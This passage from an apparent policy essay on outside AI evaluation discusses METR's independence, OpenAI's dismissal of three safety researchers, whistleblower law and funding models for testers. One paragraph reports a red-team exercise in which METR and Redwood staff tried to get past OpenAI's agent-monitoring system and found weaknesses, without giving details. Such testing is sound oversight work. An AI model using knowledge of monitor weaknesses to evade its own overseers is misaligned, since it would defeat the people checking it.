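Critics doubt that any of this is real oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges is right about the authority, but the first METR study showed that even a small team with no powers can publish a conclusion less reassuring than the company's own.

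Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, whereas METR and Anthropic had to argue about what counted as the baseline.

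### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers depend on people inside the company to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company had talked about the dismissals had discouraged staff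 from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company's rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have been inconvenient. To judge, outsiders would need to see what the researchers sent, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Other employees could become more careful without knowing who is right. If they now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, the evaluator will learn less, which lowers the chance of getting caught in the payoff model.

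METR was also working inside OpenAI that year. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Such testing requires candid conversations with the staff who built the system.

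The whistleblower rules in SB 53 don't fit this kind of dispute well. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They don't cover reports to outside testers such as METR. A company that embeds evaluators could close this gap by stating in writing what its staff may tell the evaluators, and by letting the evaluators report any pressure on those staff.

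### Who pays the tester and who chooses it

METR's funding arrangement looks much better than the old system in Gujarat. METR is funded mainly by donations, plus a little income from advising the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of leading developers. The companies do give it free use of their models, which it relies on for testing and other work. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it doesn't need any one company's goodwill to pay its staff.

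METR needs developers' goodwill to do this kind of work, because developers decide which testers to let in. A tester could skew its report to keep its access, as auditors in Gujarat did to keep their clients. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It criticised them anyway, but a newer organisation with less standing might not.

Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would force METR to withdraw. During the Anthropic study, one team member was negotiating for a job at the company, but turned down the offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

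Other critics suspect the opposite bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. METR's record doesn't clearly support either suspicion. In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic on the level of risk but doubted its position on the threshold.

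Few people have the skills for this work, and they move between employers. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report about California's law, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives developers' risk summaries, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer might leave nobody qualified to do the work.

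A regulator could still borrow from the Gujarat experiment by having developers pay into a common fund, then choosing the tester and setting the fee itself. A levy of 0.1% on sales of $67 billion would raise $67 million a year from one company, nearly as much as METR raised in its six months of fundraising. Random assignment would mean little with only a handful of qualified organisations, but the regulator could rotate them and have a second tester repeat part of each test without warning.

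Paying testers for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy from Gujarat, where an agency could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again within a couple of weeks. When two testers disagree about an AI model, the one who drew more ability out of it is usually closer to the truth, so a fund could pay a bonus to any tester who elicits a dangerous ability that the developer or the previous tester missed. That would give testers, at least, a financial reason to find that a model has passed its trigger.
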